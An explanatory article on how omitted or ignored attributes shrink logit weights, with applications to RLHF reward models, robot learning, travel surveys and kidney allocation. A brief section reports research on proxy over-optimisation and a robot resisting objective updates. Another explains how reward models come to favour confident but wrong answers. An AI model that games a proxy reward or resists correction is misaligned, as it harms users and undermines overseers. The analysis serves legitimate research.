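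Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, explains that, in general, an omitted attribute adds to the variance of the random part of utility. A linear regression estimates its error variance separately from the weights, so that estimate rises and the weights stay the same. In a logit, the analyst fixes the variance of the difference between the two Gumbel errors at π²/3, or about 3.29, so the extra noise can appear only as smaller weights.

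The economists Yatchew and Griliches gave the first straightforward derivation of this result in 1985, according to Cramer's *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005). Their paper dealt with the probit, where the errors are normal and the analyst fixes their variance at 1. If the omitted part of the utility difference has standard deviation s, dropping it divides every probit weight by √(1 + s²). This is exact when the omitted part is itself normal. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive the corresponding approximation for the logit:

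fitted weight ≈ true weight / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

The constant is the one used earlier for answer length. The weights fall to 86 per cent of their true values when s = 1, 65 per cent when s = 2, and 49 per cent when s = 3.

Matthews and Badi studied clinical trials, where random allocation makes the treatment independent of every patient characteristic, measured or not. A logistic regression that leaves out an important characteristic still underestimates the treatment's weight, however many patients take part, so the shrinkage does not depend on correlation. In a simulation with two million observations, a true weight of 0.5 and an omitted part with a variance of 3, the formula predicted 0.350 and the fitted weight was 0.347. The formula was less accurate when the omitted variance was 12 and the regression contained only the treatment. It predicted 0.220, and the fitted weight was 0.206. An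 older approximation for small effects gave −0.970 in that case.

### Effects and ratios that survive

Weights can shrink without making forecasts worse. Cramer simulated 3,000 choices that depended on two independent attributes and a logistic error, all three with the same variance. Both attributes had a weight of 1. Over 100 repetitions, dropping one attribute reduced the other's weight to 0.664 on average. But the remaining attribute's average effect on the choice probability, which is its weight times P(1 − P) averaged over the sample, was 0.129 whether or not the model included the other attribute.

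The two changes offset each other because the smaller model makes less extreme predictions. In one run, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Probabilities closer to 50 per cent lie on the steeper part of the logistic curve, where a given change in utility changes the probability more. The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge had proved that the two changes cancel exactly in a probit with a normal omitted attribute. Cramer found that they also cancelled almost exactly in a logit, even when the omitted attribute was skewed or took only two values.

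The shrunken weight is therefore the right one for some questions. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* deliberately shrinks its weights using a formula with the same constant. The original weights compare people in the same area, and the shrunken ones compare people from different areas, whose unmeasured circumstances also differ. Similarly, a weight of 0.64 on accuracy correctly describes how often accurate answers win when their tone is unknown.

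The ratios between weights also stay about the same if the omitted part is independent of the measured attributes and has the same variance for every pair, because all the weights then shrink by about the same factor. If the omitted part is correlated with the measured attributes, the correlation adds a different amount to each weight before the shrinkage and so changes the ratios, as happened with cable television.

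Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. If a developer finds a weight of 0.8 on accuracy in medical questions and 0.52 in casual conversation, annotators may still value accuracy equally in both. An unrecorded attribute with s = 2 that matters only in casual conversation would produce this difference.

### When the error distribution is wrong

Dropping an attribute also makes the assumed error distribution slightly wrong, because the sum of a normal omitted part and a logistic error is not quite logistic. Cramer tested this separately by keeping both attributes in the model and changing only the error distribution. The true weight was 1, and the fitted weight was 0.956 with normal errors and 1.036 with skewed lognormal errors. It fell substantially, to 0.835, only in an extreme case where the error took two values with equal probability. Cramer concluded that the logit is robust enough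 for most applied work.

That conclusion is reasonable for average effects, but the simulation could not have revealed a distorted ratio. Its two attributes had the same distribution and the same weight, so their fitted weights would be about equal whatever the error distribution. In 1983, Paul Ruud found a condition under which assuming the wrong error distribution still gives the correct ratios between weights. Among pairs with a given true utility difference, the average difference in each attribute must be proportional to that utility difference. Jointly normal attributes, like those in Cramer's simulation, satisfy this condition, but counts of headers or bullet points usually do not. Ruud called the condition too restrictive to apply generally.

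*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids the assumption by estimating the error distribution along with the reward. The method starts from the earlier formula for a system trained with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. That formula can be rearranged to compute, from any trained system, the implied reward difference between any two answers. For each candidate system, one version of the method finds the increasing curve that best predicts the observed choices from these differences, then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. The usual approach does the same but fixes the curve in advance as logistic.

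Kallus shows that, with enough variety in the answers, choices determine reward differences up to a single scale factor, even when the curve is free. If A's reward exceeds B's by u and B's exceeds C's by v, then A's must exceed C's by u + v. Only a uniform stretch of the rewards preserves such sums for all triples of answers, so bending the curve cannot offset an uneven stretch.

The method still assumes that the random part has the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers, and that the model in training can represent the best possible system. The free curve can therefore account for the varying moods and backgrounds of annotators, but it cannot make up for a property of the answers that the model cannot represent. Kallus presents the experiments, on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model, as proofs of concept.

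### Shrinkage acts like a stronger penalty

Shrinkage makes no difference to a developer who picks the best of several answers, because multiplying every reward by 0.65 leaves the answers in the same order. It does matter in training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, because the trained system depends on reward divided by τ. Shrinking the reward to 65 per cent therefore has the same effect as raising τ, the weight on the penalty, by about 54 per cent. In the earlier example, with τ = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.3, shrinkage reduces how often the trained system writes the better answer from 95 to 87 per cent.

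Kallus sets a fixed limit on how far the trained system may move from its starting point, instead of a fixed penalty. The scale of the reward then makes no difference. If all rewards shrink to 65 per cent of their size, the τ that brings the system to the limit also falls to 65 per cent, and the trained system is the same. A developer who adjusts τ until the trained system's answers look right will get much the same result, perhaps without knowing that the weights had shrunk.

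Neither approach helps when the shrinkage differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose annotators judge mathematics answers only on recorded attributes, but an unrecorded attribute with s = 2 also affects their choices about travel advice. With one τ for all prompts, the penalty is effectively 54 per cent stronger on travel answers than on mathematics answers, even if annotators care equally about accuracy in both. A single overall budget does not correct this imbalance, because it still implies a single τ.

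### A robot arm that measures its own fit

If missing attributes make choices look noisier, unusually noisy choices may indicate that an attribute is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table.

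The researchers specified three features by hand: the speed of the arm's movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. The cost of a movement was a weighted sum of these, and they assumed that people choose a movement with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). This is a logit over movements, with β as the scale. To separate β from the weights, they fixed the size of the weight vector at 1. β then measures how well the best combination of known features explains what a person did. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

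Twelve people guided the arm by hand. In ten of the twelve demonstrations of keeping the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β. The participants also tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that none of the features measured, and β was then low for every combination of weights.

The researchers then had people start from a different position, where some movements that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The test therefore misses the kind of omission that caused problems with answer length.

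In a second experiment, another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it while it was moving. The robot compared the force of each push with the smallest force that would have changed a known feature by the same amount. For example, an efficient push to lower the cup goes straight down, so if most of the force goes sideways, the person is probably trying to change something else. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the two squared forces, and it was significantly higher when people were correcting a feature the robot knew about.

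Bobu and colleagues then tested with twelve more participants whether the estimate improves learning. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each type, the robot's features did not include the property that needed correcting. An ordinary learning method treated every push as information about the known features, so when people straightened the cup, they unintentionally changed how high the robot carried it. The new method changed the weights less when β was low. It ended significantly closer to the desired movement than the ordinary method when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two did equally well when it was not.

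Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that discounts a correction still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Missing feature or careless teacher?

A low β may also mean that the teacher is careless, or that people move differently from what the robot's model assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the human. For example, when they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the mathematically best movement goes straight down and stays there. The demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature and the participants did what they were asked. The robot did find the right weights from all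 twelve demonstrations combined.

The test for corrections worked partly because the researchers had told people what to correct, so the researchers could measure the typical β with and without the relevant feature and interpret new pushes against those values. Without such a baseline, a fitted scale of 65 per cent could equally come from an omitted attribute with s = 2 or from a teacher whose errors are about one and a half times as large.

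Asking the same question twice can help separate the two explanations. In the example with accuracy and tone, an annotator who judges the same pair twice makes the same choice 63 per cent of the time, because the tone of the answers does not change. An annotator with the same overall results but purely random errors repeats the first choice only 55 per cent of the time. The extra agreement shows that the model is missing something stable, but does not identify what.

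Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot with a low β could switch to a richer set of features. But they warned that a richer set weakens the test, since some combination of features will explain almost any single demonstration. Neural reward models have this problem much more than an arm with three features does. In later robot experiments, Hwang and colleagues asked people to give reasons for their choices, which provides information about the relevant feature that a measure of fit cannot.

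### Optimising an incomplete list

If the missing attribute is independent of the measured ones in the starting model's answers, training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty does not change its average, so the developer misses a chance to improve the attribute but does not make it worse. However, attributes that are unrelated in ordinary answers may compete for a limited resource, such as the reader's attention, once training pushes some of them to extremes.

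Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case mathematically. A person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, and a resource constraint limits how high all the attributes can be at once. A robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such problems to the principal-agent problem in economics, where a principal sets incentives for an agent whose actions are only partly observable.

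Their main theorem is that optimising any such proxy completely will push true utility below any given level, if an ignored attribute can fall low enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all feasible states with at least the given utility. Reducing an ignored attribute there frees resources to increase a listed one, which raises the proxy above its value in any state with the required utility. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end up below that level.

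A two-attribute example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose utility is −exp(−a) − exp(−b), a + b cannot exceed zero, and the robot maximises only a. Utility falls from −2 at a = b = 0 to about −148 at a = 5 and b = −5, and to about −22,000 at a = 10 and b = −10.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Utility must deteriorate when the robot trades one attribute for another indefinitely. Formally, the feasible states with at least any given utility must form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns to each attribute are a typical reason why they would.
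- The ignored attribute must be able to fall very far. If b in the example cannot go below −1, utility never drops below −3.1.
- The robot must optimise the proxy completely, and the proxy must never change.

If utility and resource use are both weighted sums, the first assumption fails. Each transfer from an ignored attribute to a listed one then changes utility by the same amount, and ignoring the less valuable attribute can be the right choice. The theorem therefore applies only if the true utility or the resource constraint is more complicated than the linear formula that this kind of reward learning starts with.

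The loss is also limited in the paper's own illustration. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when all four are at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with those two at 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. Pushing diversity below zero would not allow more revenue or engagement, because the square of a negative number also counts towards the limit of 100.

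Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot holds every ignored attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. The person can instead keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot moves slowly, wastes no resources and does not resist the updates. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy much of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

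In RLHF, the Kullback-Leibler penalty prevents complete optimisation, and in the recommender example utility rises before it falls, so the damage depends on where training stops. Shrinkage offers some protection, because a missing attribute that strongly affects choices also makes the fitted reward smaller, which keeps the trained system closer to its starting point for a given τ. But a developer who sees that training has had little effect may lower τ to compensate. That restores the full pressure on the listed attributes, while the reward still omits the missing one.

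## Ignored attributes: valuation surveys and robot teachers

Programme quality affected cable customers' choices but was missing from the model. People may also ignore an attribute that the analyst recorded, which economists call attribute non-attendance. A traveller comparing three train journeys in a survey may skip the line about delays, and an annotator comparing two long answers may not check their facts. When some people ignore an attribute, its fitted weight is smaller than it would have been if everyone had considered it.

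Most of the economic research on ignored attributes concerns valuation surveys, in which people choose among hypothetical options so that analysts can estimate what they would pay for each attribute. Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, trace this research to a 2005 paper by Hensher, Rose and Greene, which examined how estimates of willingness to pay change if the model allows for attributes that a respondent treated as irrelevant. People may ignore an attribute to save effort or because it does not matter to them. They may also care about it too little for any of the differences in the survey to change their choice.

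### What pooled choices hide

Suppose that half of a group gives an attribute a weight of 2 and the other half ignores it. When two options differ only by one unit of this attribute, the first half picks the option with more of it 88 per cent of the time and the second half 50 per cent. The pooled share is 69 per cent, the same as if everyone gave the attribute a weight of 0.80. An analyst who fits a single weight to these choices therefore gets 0.80, although each person's actual weight is either 2 or 0.

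Larger differences make the two populations easier to tell apart. At a difference of three units, the mixed population picks the better option 75 per cent of the time and the uniform one 92 per cent. Repeated choices by the same person also help. Over ten pairs with a one-unit difference, attentive people in the mixed population pick the better option about nine times and inattentive people about five, whereas everyone in the uniform population would average seven. This second comparison is possible only if the preference dataset records who made each choice.

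### Asking respondents and tracking their eyes

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask people which attributes they ignored. Hess and Hensher used a survey in which 237 Australian drivers each made 16 choices between their current route and two alternatives. The routes differed in driving time, congestion, variability, running cost and tolls. Afterwards, the drivers said which of these attributes they had ignored. Taking such answers literally means setting the corresponding weights to zero, but earlier studies had found that people who say they ignored an attribute often still respond to it, though less strongly than others do.

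Hess and Hensher therefore treated the drivers' answers as a second outcome to explain, alongside their choices. In their model, each driver has a hidden importance rating α for each attribute. A low α makes the driver more likely to report having ignored the attribute and shrinks the attribute's weight, which equals β × exp(λα). The estimates fitted this pattern. The model also gave more plausible willingness-to-pay values than one that used the drivers' answers to explain their choices. People who say they ignored an attribute may often mean that it mattered less to them.

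Eye-tracking replaces people's own reports with a record of where they looked. A fare that someone never looked at can't have affected their choice. But eye-tracking can't show that someone used an attribute, because a person can read a fare and then disregard it.

### A class of people with zero weight

A third method infers non-attendance from the choices alone. It uses a latent class model, which sorts people, with probabilities, into a few groups with different weights. For a single attribute there are two groups, and one of them has its weight fixed at zero:

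probability of a person's choices = π × (their probability if the weight is 0) + (1 − π) × (their probability if the weight is w)

The analyst estimates w and π, and interprets π as the share of people who ignored the attribute. With six attributes, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of used and ignored attributes, including one in which a person ignores all six and chooses at random.

This method often finds a great deal of non-attendance. Scarpa and colleagues (2009) estimated that 90 per cent of their respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) call this figure staggering in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*. Taken literally, it would mean that nine in ten people would pay any price for the smallest improvement in another attribute.

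Hess and colleagues argue that the zero class also collects people with small weights. Suppose w is 2 and someone picks the better option in six of ten pairs with a one-unit difference. This record is about ten times as likely with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 2, so the model will usually place this person in the zero class. A weight of 0.4 would explain the record slightly better than 0 does, but the model allows only 0 and 2.

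They tested the argument on three surveys: 368 rail and bus commuters in Britain, 996 British rail commuters, and 915 respondents to a survey by the airline LAN. First, they kept two classes for each attribute but estimated the weight in both. If many people had truly ignored an attribute, the smaller weight should have been close to zero. This was true of only one attribute of six in the first survey, two of five in the second and two of seven in the third. In the first survey, the smaller fare weight was −0.85 per pound and applied to about half of the commuters. Under that weight, each extra pound still cuts the odds of choosing a journey by more than half.

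Hess and colleagues then restored the zero class but let everyone else's weights vary continuously from person to person, as in a mixed logit, a logit whose weights follow an estimated distribution. They used the lognormal distribution, which allows many small weights alongside a few very large ones. The table shows the estimated share of people with zero weight for selected attributes.

| Survey | Attribute | Zero class, one other weight | Zero class, other weights vary |
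|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | Text alerts about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline survey | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

Non-attendance fell for every attribute in all three surveys. In the first survey, it fell to zero for fares, travel times and crowding, which few commuters can ignore. It remained high for extras such as wifi, which many people plausibly do not care about.

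The estimates for the first survey imply that only about 1 per cent of commuters had a fare weight smaller than 0.1 per pound, far fewer than the 44 per cent whom the simpler model had placed in the zero class. This suggests that the lognormal distribution is not hiding the people who ignored the fare by giving them weights just above zero. However, the results depend on the chosen distribution, and Hess and colleagues accept that their own model may still confuse some small weights with zero weights. They also point out that an attribute may appear ignored because the survey contained too few choices in which it could have made a difference.

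The mistake has a large effect on willingness to pay. In the first survey, the simple zero-class model values an hour of travel time at 46 pence, compared with £2.16 in an ordinary logit and £6.09 when the other weights vary. The figure is low partly because the analyst has to count the 53 per cent who supposedly ignored travel time as willing to pay nothing, and leave out those who supposedly ignored the fare, because their willingness to pay would be infinite. Among people who use both attributes, the ratio of the weights implies 99 pence an hour.

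Hess and colleagues conclude that it may be better to drop the zero class and use an ordinary mixed logit, which fitted all three surveys better than the simple zero-class model. Adding a zero class to the mixed logit improved the fit further, so they do not rule out that some respondents ignore attributes.

### A rationality parameter for each robot feature

People who teach robots also neglect attributes, and a robot's engineers can do something that survey analysts rarely can, which is to go back and ask for more information. The coffee-carrying robot in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues had one rationality parameter β for all its features, so a low value meant only that people's behaviour fitted the model poorly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own:

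probability of a movement ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the value of a feature over the whole movement, θ is its true weight, and β measures how consistently the teacher attends to it. A person who cares about the laptop but forgets it while trying to keep the cup upright has a large θ and a β near zero for distance to the laptop.

The data determine only the product of β and θ, as with a single scale. But a separate β for each feature does not cancel out of the weight ratios, and if a feature's β is zero, every value of its θ fits equally well. Hess and Hensher noted the same obstacle for the exp(λα) in their model, which is also a separate scale for each attribute. They could estimate it only because the drivers had answered questions about which attributes they ignored. Merker and colleagues get the extra information by asking for new demonstrations.

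Their method has four steps:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If someone always keeps the cup about equally far from the laptop, they are probably controlling that distance.
2. It compares this variance with simulated demonstrations, some of which pursue the feature and some of which ignore it, and finds the set of neglected features that best explains the data.
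3. The robot names these features, saying for instance that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for further demonstrations.
4. The learning algorithm combines both sets. It assumes a low β for the neglected features in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, with the reverse for the other features.

High variance can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature. To avoid asking about such features, the method first has a language model, GPT-5.2, judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This filter worked well in simulation, where the robot had to disregard its distance to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. But it replaces the teacher's own values with a guess about what people in general want. Merker and colleagues suggest a later version could first ask the teacher whether the feature matters.

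Another experiment compared ways for the robot to request more demonstrations from twelve people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. In one condition the robot only asked; in another it first performed the movement it had learned; in the third it named the neglected feature. Rewards improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale normalised to the range of possible rewards. They fell by 0.018 when it only asked and by 0.016 when it first performed the movement.

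These figures overstate the effect of the explanation on the demonstrations, because the algorithm used the special β values only in the explanation condition. The differences were no longer significant when it used them in all three conditions, and the reward fell by 0.017 when it left them out in the explanation condition. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the algorithm information about what the person was attending to. The explanation still helped, because without it nobody would know which values to use. Participants who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

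### Asking about the neglected feature

Demonstrating a movement again is hard for someone who already struggled to control several things at once. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), instead has the robot show pairs of movements and ask which the person prefers. The learning algorithm keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose answer should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, and that pair tends to differ in the neglected features.

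In simulation, this improved the reward by up to 30.8 per cent over a standard method that takes the original demonstrations at face value. The largest gain came after four questions, in a kitchen scene where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. The average gain over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features was 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten.

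The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they answer. Merker and colleagues tested this explanation with another twelve participants, who used both the old and new methods with and without it. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The new method and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and the explanation helped more with the new method. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although participants did not significantly prefer having it.

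However, directing attention to one feature removes information about trade-offs. Someone who compares two movements only by their distance to the laptop shows whether they prefer more distance, but not how much closeness to the table they would give up for it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the quality of rewards learned with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant in the user study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Economists need people to consider both attributes to estimate the ratio of their weights. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the neglected feature becomes clear.

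Participants in both user studies were told in advance what the robot should take into account, and the robot always named the feature it had failed to learn. The studies therefore show that guidance helps when a neglected feature matters, but neither included people who were indifferent to the laptop.

### Annotators who miss factual errors

Factual accuracy is the attribute that annotators of language models are most likely to overlook, because checking it takes far more work than noticing tone or layout. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in answers from several language models, and another group rate the same answers for overall quality. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

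Some of the low weight on factual errors may come from poor marking, though it could also mean that people care little about facts. The regression relied on crowdworkers to find the errors, and when the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had missed many. Random mistakes in measuring an attribute shrink its estimated weight. The researchers also used hidden instructions to make some answers sound more or less assertive, and crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though better answers may also sound more confident.

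The language models in that experiment are now very old, but newer work confirms that people miss errors in more polished answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three people judged every pair. They called 18 per cent of the pairs ties, and when they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 77 per cent of the time.

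Two different groups of annotators could produce that 77 per cent. Annotators in the first group notice the error in 54 per cent of the pairs and always pick the other answer, and they guess in the rest. Annotators in the second group notice every error but give it a weight of only 1.2, so other considerations and chance often outweigh it. A fact-checking tool would help the first group but not the second, which already notices the errors.

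*When Should I Trust This?*, an October 2026 study of labels that indicate how reliable a chatbot's answer is, offers some evidence for the first explanation. In the study, labels showing confidence or sources raised people's ratings of an answer slightly. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, their effect largely disappeared, and correctness affected participants' opinions more than anything else did. People evidently value accuracy when they can see it. But ratings given just after learning that an answer is wrong may exaggerate how much accuracy matters in ordinary use.

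The wish to save effort explains part of the problem, though perhaps not much of it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected a machine's suggestions showed a weak tendency to leave errors in place to save work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Paying people more to look for an error may not help if they lack the time or knowledge to find it.

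Meanwhile, attributes that are easy to see receive substantial weights. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear reward with 50 named features to HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons. The feature for clear, distinct sections had one of the largest weights, 0.206, though educational content had a larger one, 0.283.

Unseen errors are especially harmful in answers with an attractive style. Suppose that all annotators give a confident tone a weight of 1.5 and would give the absence of an error a weight of 2, but only half of them notice the error. When they compare a correct, cautious answer with a wrong, confident one, those who notice the error prefer the correct answer 62 per cent of the time, and the others prefer it 18 per cent of the time. The wrong answer therefore wins 60 per cent of all comparisons, although every annotator would lean towards the correct one if they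 knew about the error. A system trained to produce winning answers will learn to give confident, wrong ones.

Replacing people with language models does not by itself solve the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with people on answers that researchers had made longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon. Both kinds of model favoured the altered answers more often than people did. Access to outside evidence is more promising. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, a simple judge based on GPT-4o found the better answer 63 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent once it could check claims by searching the web. With a more elaborate prompt, the same model reached 78 per cent without searching, and searching added only two points. This suggests that the simple judge had partly failed to consider facts it could assess.

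### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to make people behave as the model assumes, instead of making the model fit people's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses points for each step, gains points for collecting coins and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rewards and then compared short stretches of two routes.

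People can compare such routes in at least two ways. They can add up the rewards within each stretch, which favours a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal. Or they can judge each stretch by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible driving, which favours the vehicle that heads for the goal. Most reward learning assumes that people add up rewards, but when participants were given no guidance, regret fitted their choices better.

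The researchers tried three ways of changing this:

- Displaying the relevant number for each route made choices fit the intended model significantly better, whichever of the two it was. This shows that people respond to such information, but in practice nobody could calculate the numbers without already knowing the reward.
- Teaching people to calculate the number also worked for both models in the same game. In a new game, people continued to add up rewards as they had learned to, but training in regret had no significant effect, perhaps because it was too tiring.
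- Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards adding up rewards, while asking which showed better decision-making had no significant effect.

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each condition. Better conformity also did not always lead to a better reward function. After people had learned to add up rewards, the function fitted to their choices performed worse than one fitted to untrained people's choices. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question written to encourage one way of judging significantly moved people towards a different one.

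Because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught participants the true rewards, they could check whether an intervention helped people express them. A developer who trains annotators to look for factual errors can't check this. If the fitted weight on accuracy then rises from 0.8 to 2, the training may have helped annotators notice what they already cared about, or it may have taught them what the developer cares about.

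### Unvalued or unseen?

We can't tell from choices alone whether a person ignored an attribute because it didn't matter to them or because they didn't notice it. More choices of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the product of attention and value. Consistency doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because an annotator who never checks facts can give the same answer every time.

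A third possibility is that the person has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe annotators who answer because the task requires an answer, and others who construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. They note that random utility models do not distinguish a weak preference from an absent one. The practical effect can be considerable. In data where people judged whether prompts were harmful, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

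The most direct test is to reveal the attribute and let the person choose again. An annotator might compare two answers unaided, then see a list of the factual errors in each and reconsider. If the choice changes, the annotator had probably missed the errors. If it stays the same, the errors probably matter less to this person than the other differences between the answers. But a list of errors draws attention to them, so the annotator may give them more weight in the second choice than they would on reflection. In the first robot study, people whom the robot had asked about one feature controlled the others less consistently. If some annotators saw a list of errors and others saw a summary of what each answer leaves out, comparing their choices would at least show how much the choice depends on what they see last.

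The right weight depends on what it will be used for. An economist who wants to predict ticket sales should keep the low weight on wifi if passengers will also ignore wifi at the station. They have reason to distrust a zero weight on fares, though, since people who ignore prices in a survey still have to pay them when they travel. Hess and colleagues suspect that people ignore cost mostly because the surveys are hypothetical. A chatbot developer usually wants the weight people would give to an error if they knew about it, because users will act on the answer and may discover the error later.

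Rounding a small weight down to zero also does more harm in training than in a forecast. Suppose that each minor error lowers an answer's value by 0.1, and that the answers in the training comparisons never differ by more than one such error. The less faulty answer wins 52.5 per cent of these comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from indifference, so a forecast that ignores the errors is almost as good as one that includes them. But a reward with a zero weight does not penalise errors, and a system trained on it may produce answers with twenty of them. Those errors lower an answer's value by 2, which is as large as the entire benefit of accuracy in the earlier examples.

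## Kidney allocation: a choice survey used to train an algorithm

Researchers usually use valuation surveys to estimate what people would pay for wifi or a faster train. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used a very similar survey to set the priorities of an algorithm that matches patients with kidney donors. They tested the algorithm only in simulations, but the study covers every step from the choice of attributes to who gains and who loses. Later studies by some of the same researchers examined whether people decide such cases using anything like a weighted sum of the attributes.

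### From survey answers to a tie-breaker

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that provides the most transplants, and several sets often tie for the most. Suppose two patients of blood type B each have a donor of type A, and one patient of type A has a donor of type B. Only one type B patient can swap, and the standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break such ties using people's moral judgements.

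They first asked 100 people recruited online which attributes an allocation policy morally should and should not consider. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question gave age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, had 53 and 5, and general health had 44 and 9. The researchers kept only these three attributes. Having dependants came fourth, with 18 and 5.

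Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and everyone judged every pair. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers in two ways. The first gave each of the eight patients a separate score. The second used a weighted sum of the three attributes, so each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for cancer. (The published table seems to list the second set of scores out of step with its row labels, since the factors multiply out only in the order below.)

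| Patient | Separate score | Score from three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

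Both methods rank the patients identically, but the separate scores don't quite fit a weighted sum. Cancer reduces a young light drinker's score to 24 per cent of its value without cancer, but an old light drinker's only to 34 per cent. This may be because the patient at the top of the table has no unfavourable attributes, which makes choices involving this patient unusually easy. A single set of scores also hides disagreement between respondents, a problem that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses with a demand model from economics.

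Scores of 1 and 0.236 imply that people choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean saving the first patient is four times as important. The adapted algorithm therefore uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total patient score from those that achieve this number.

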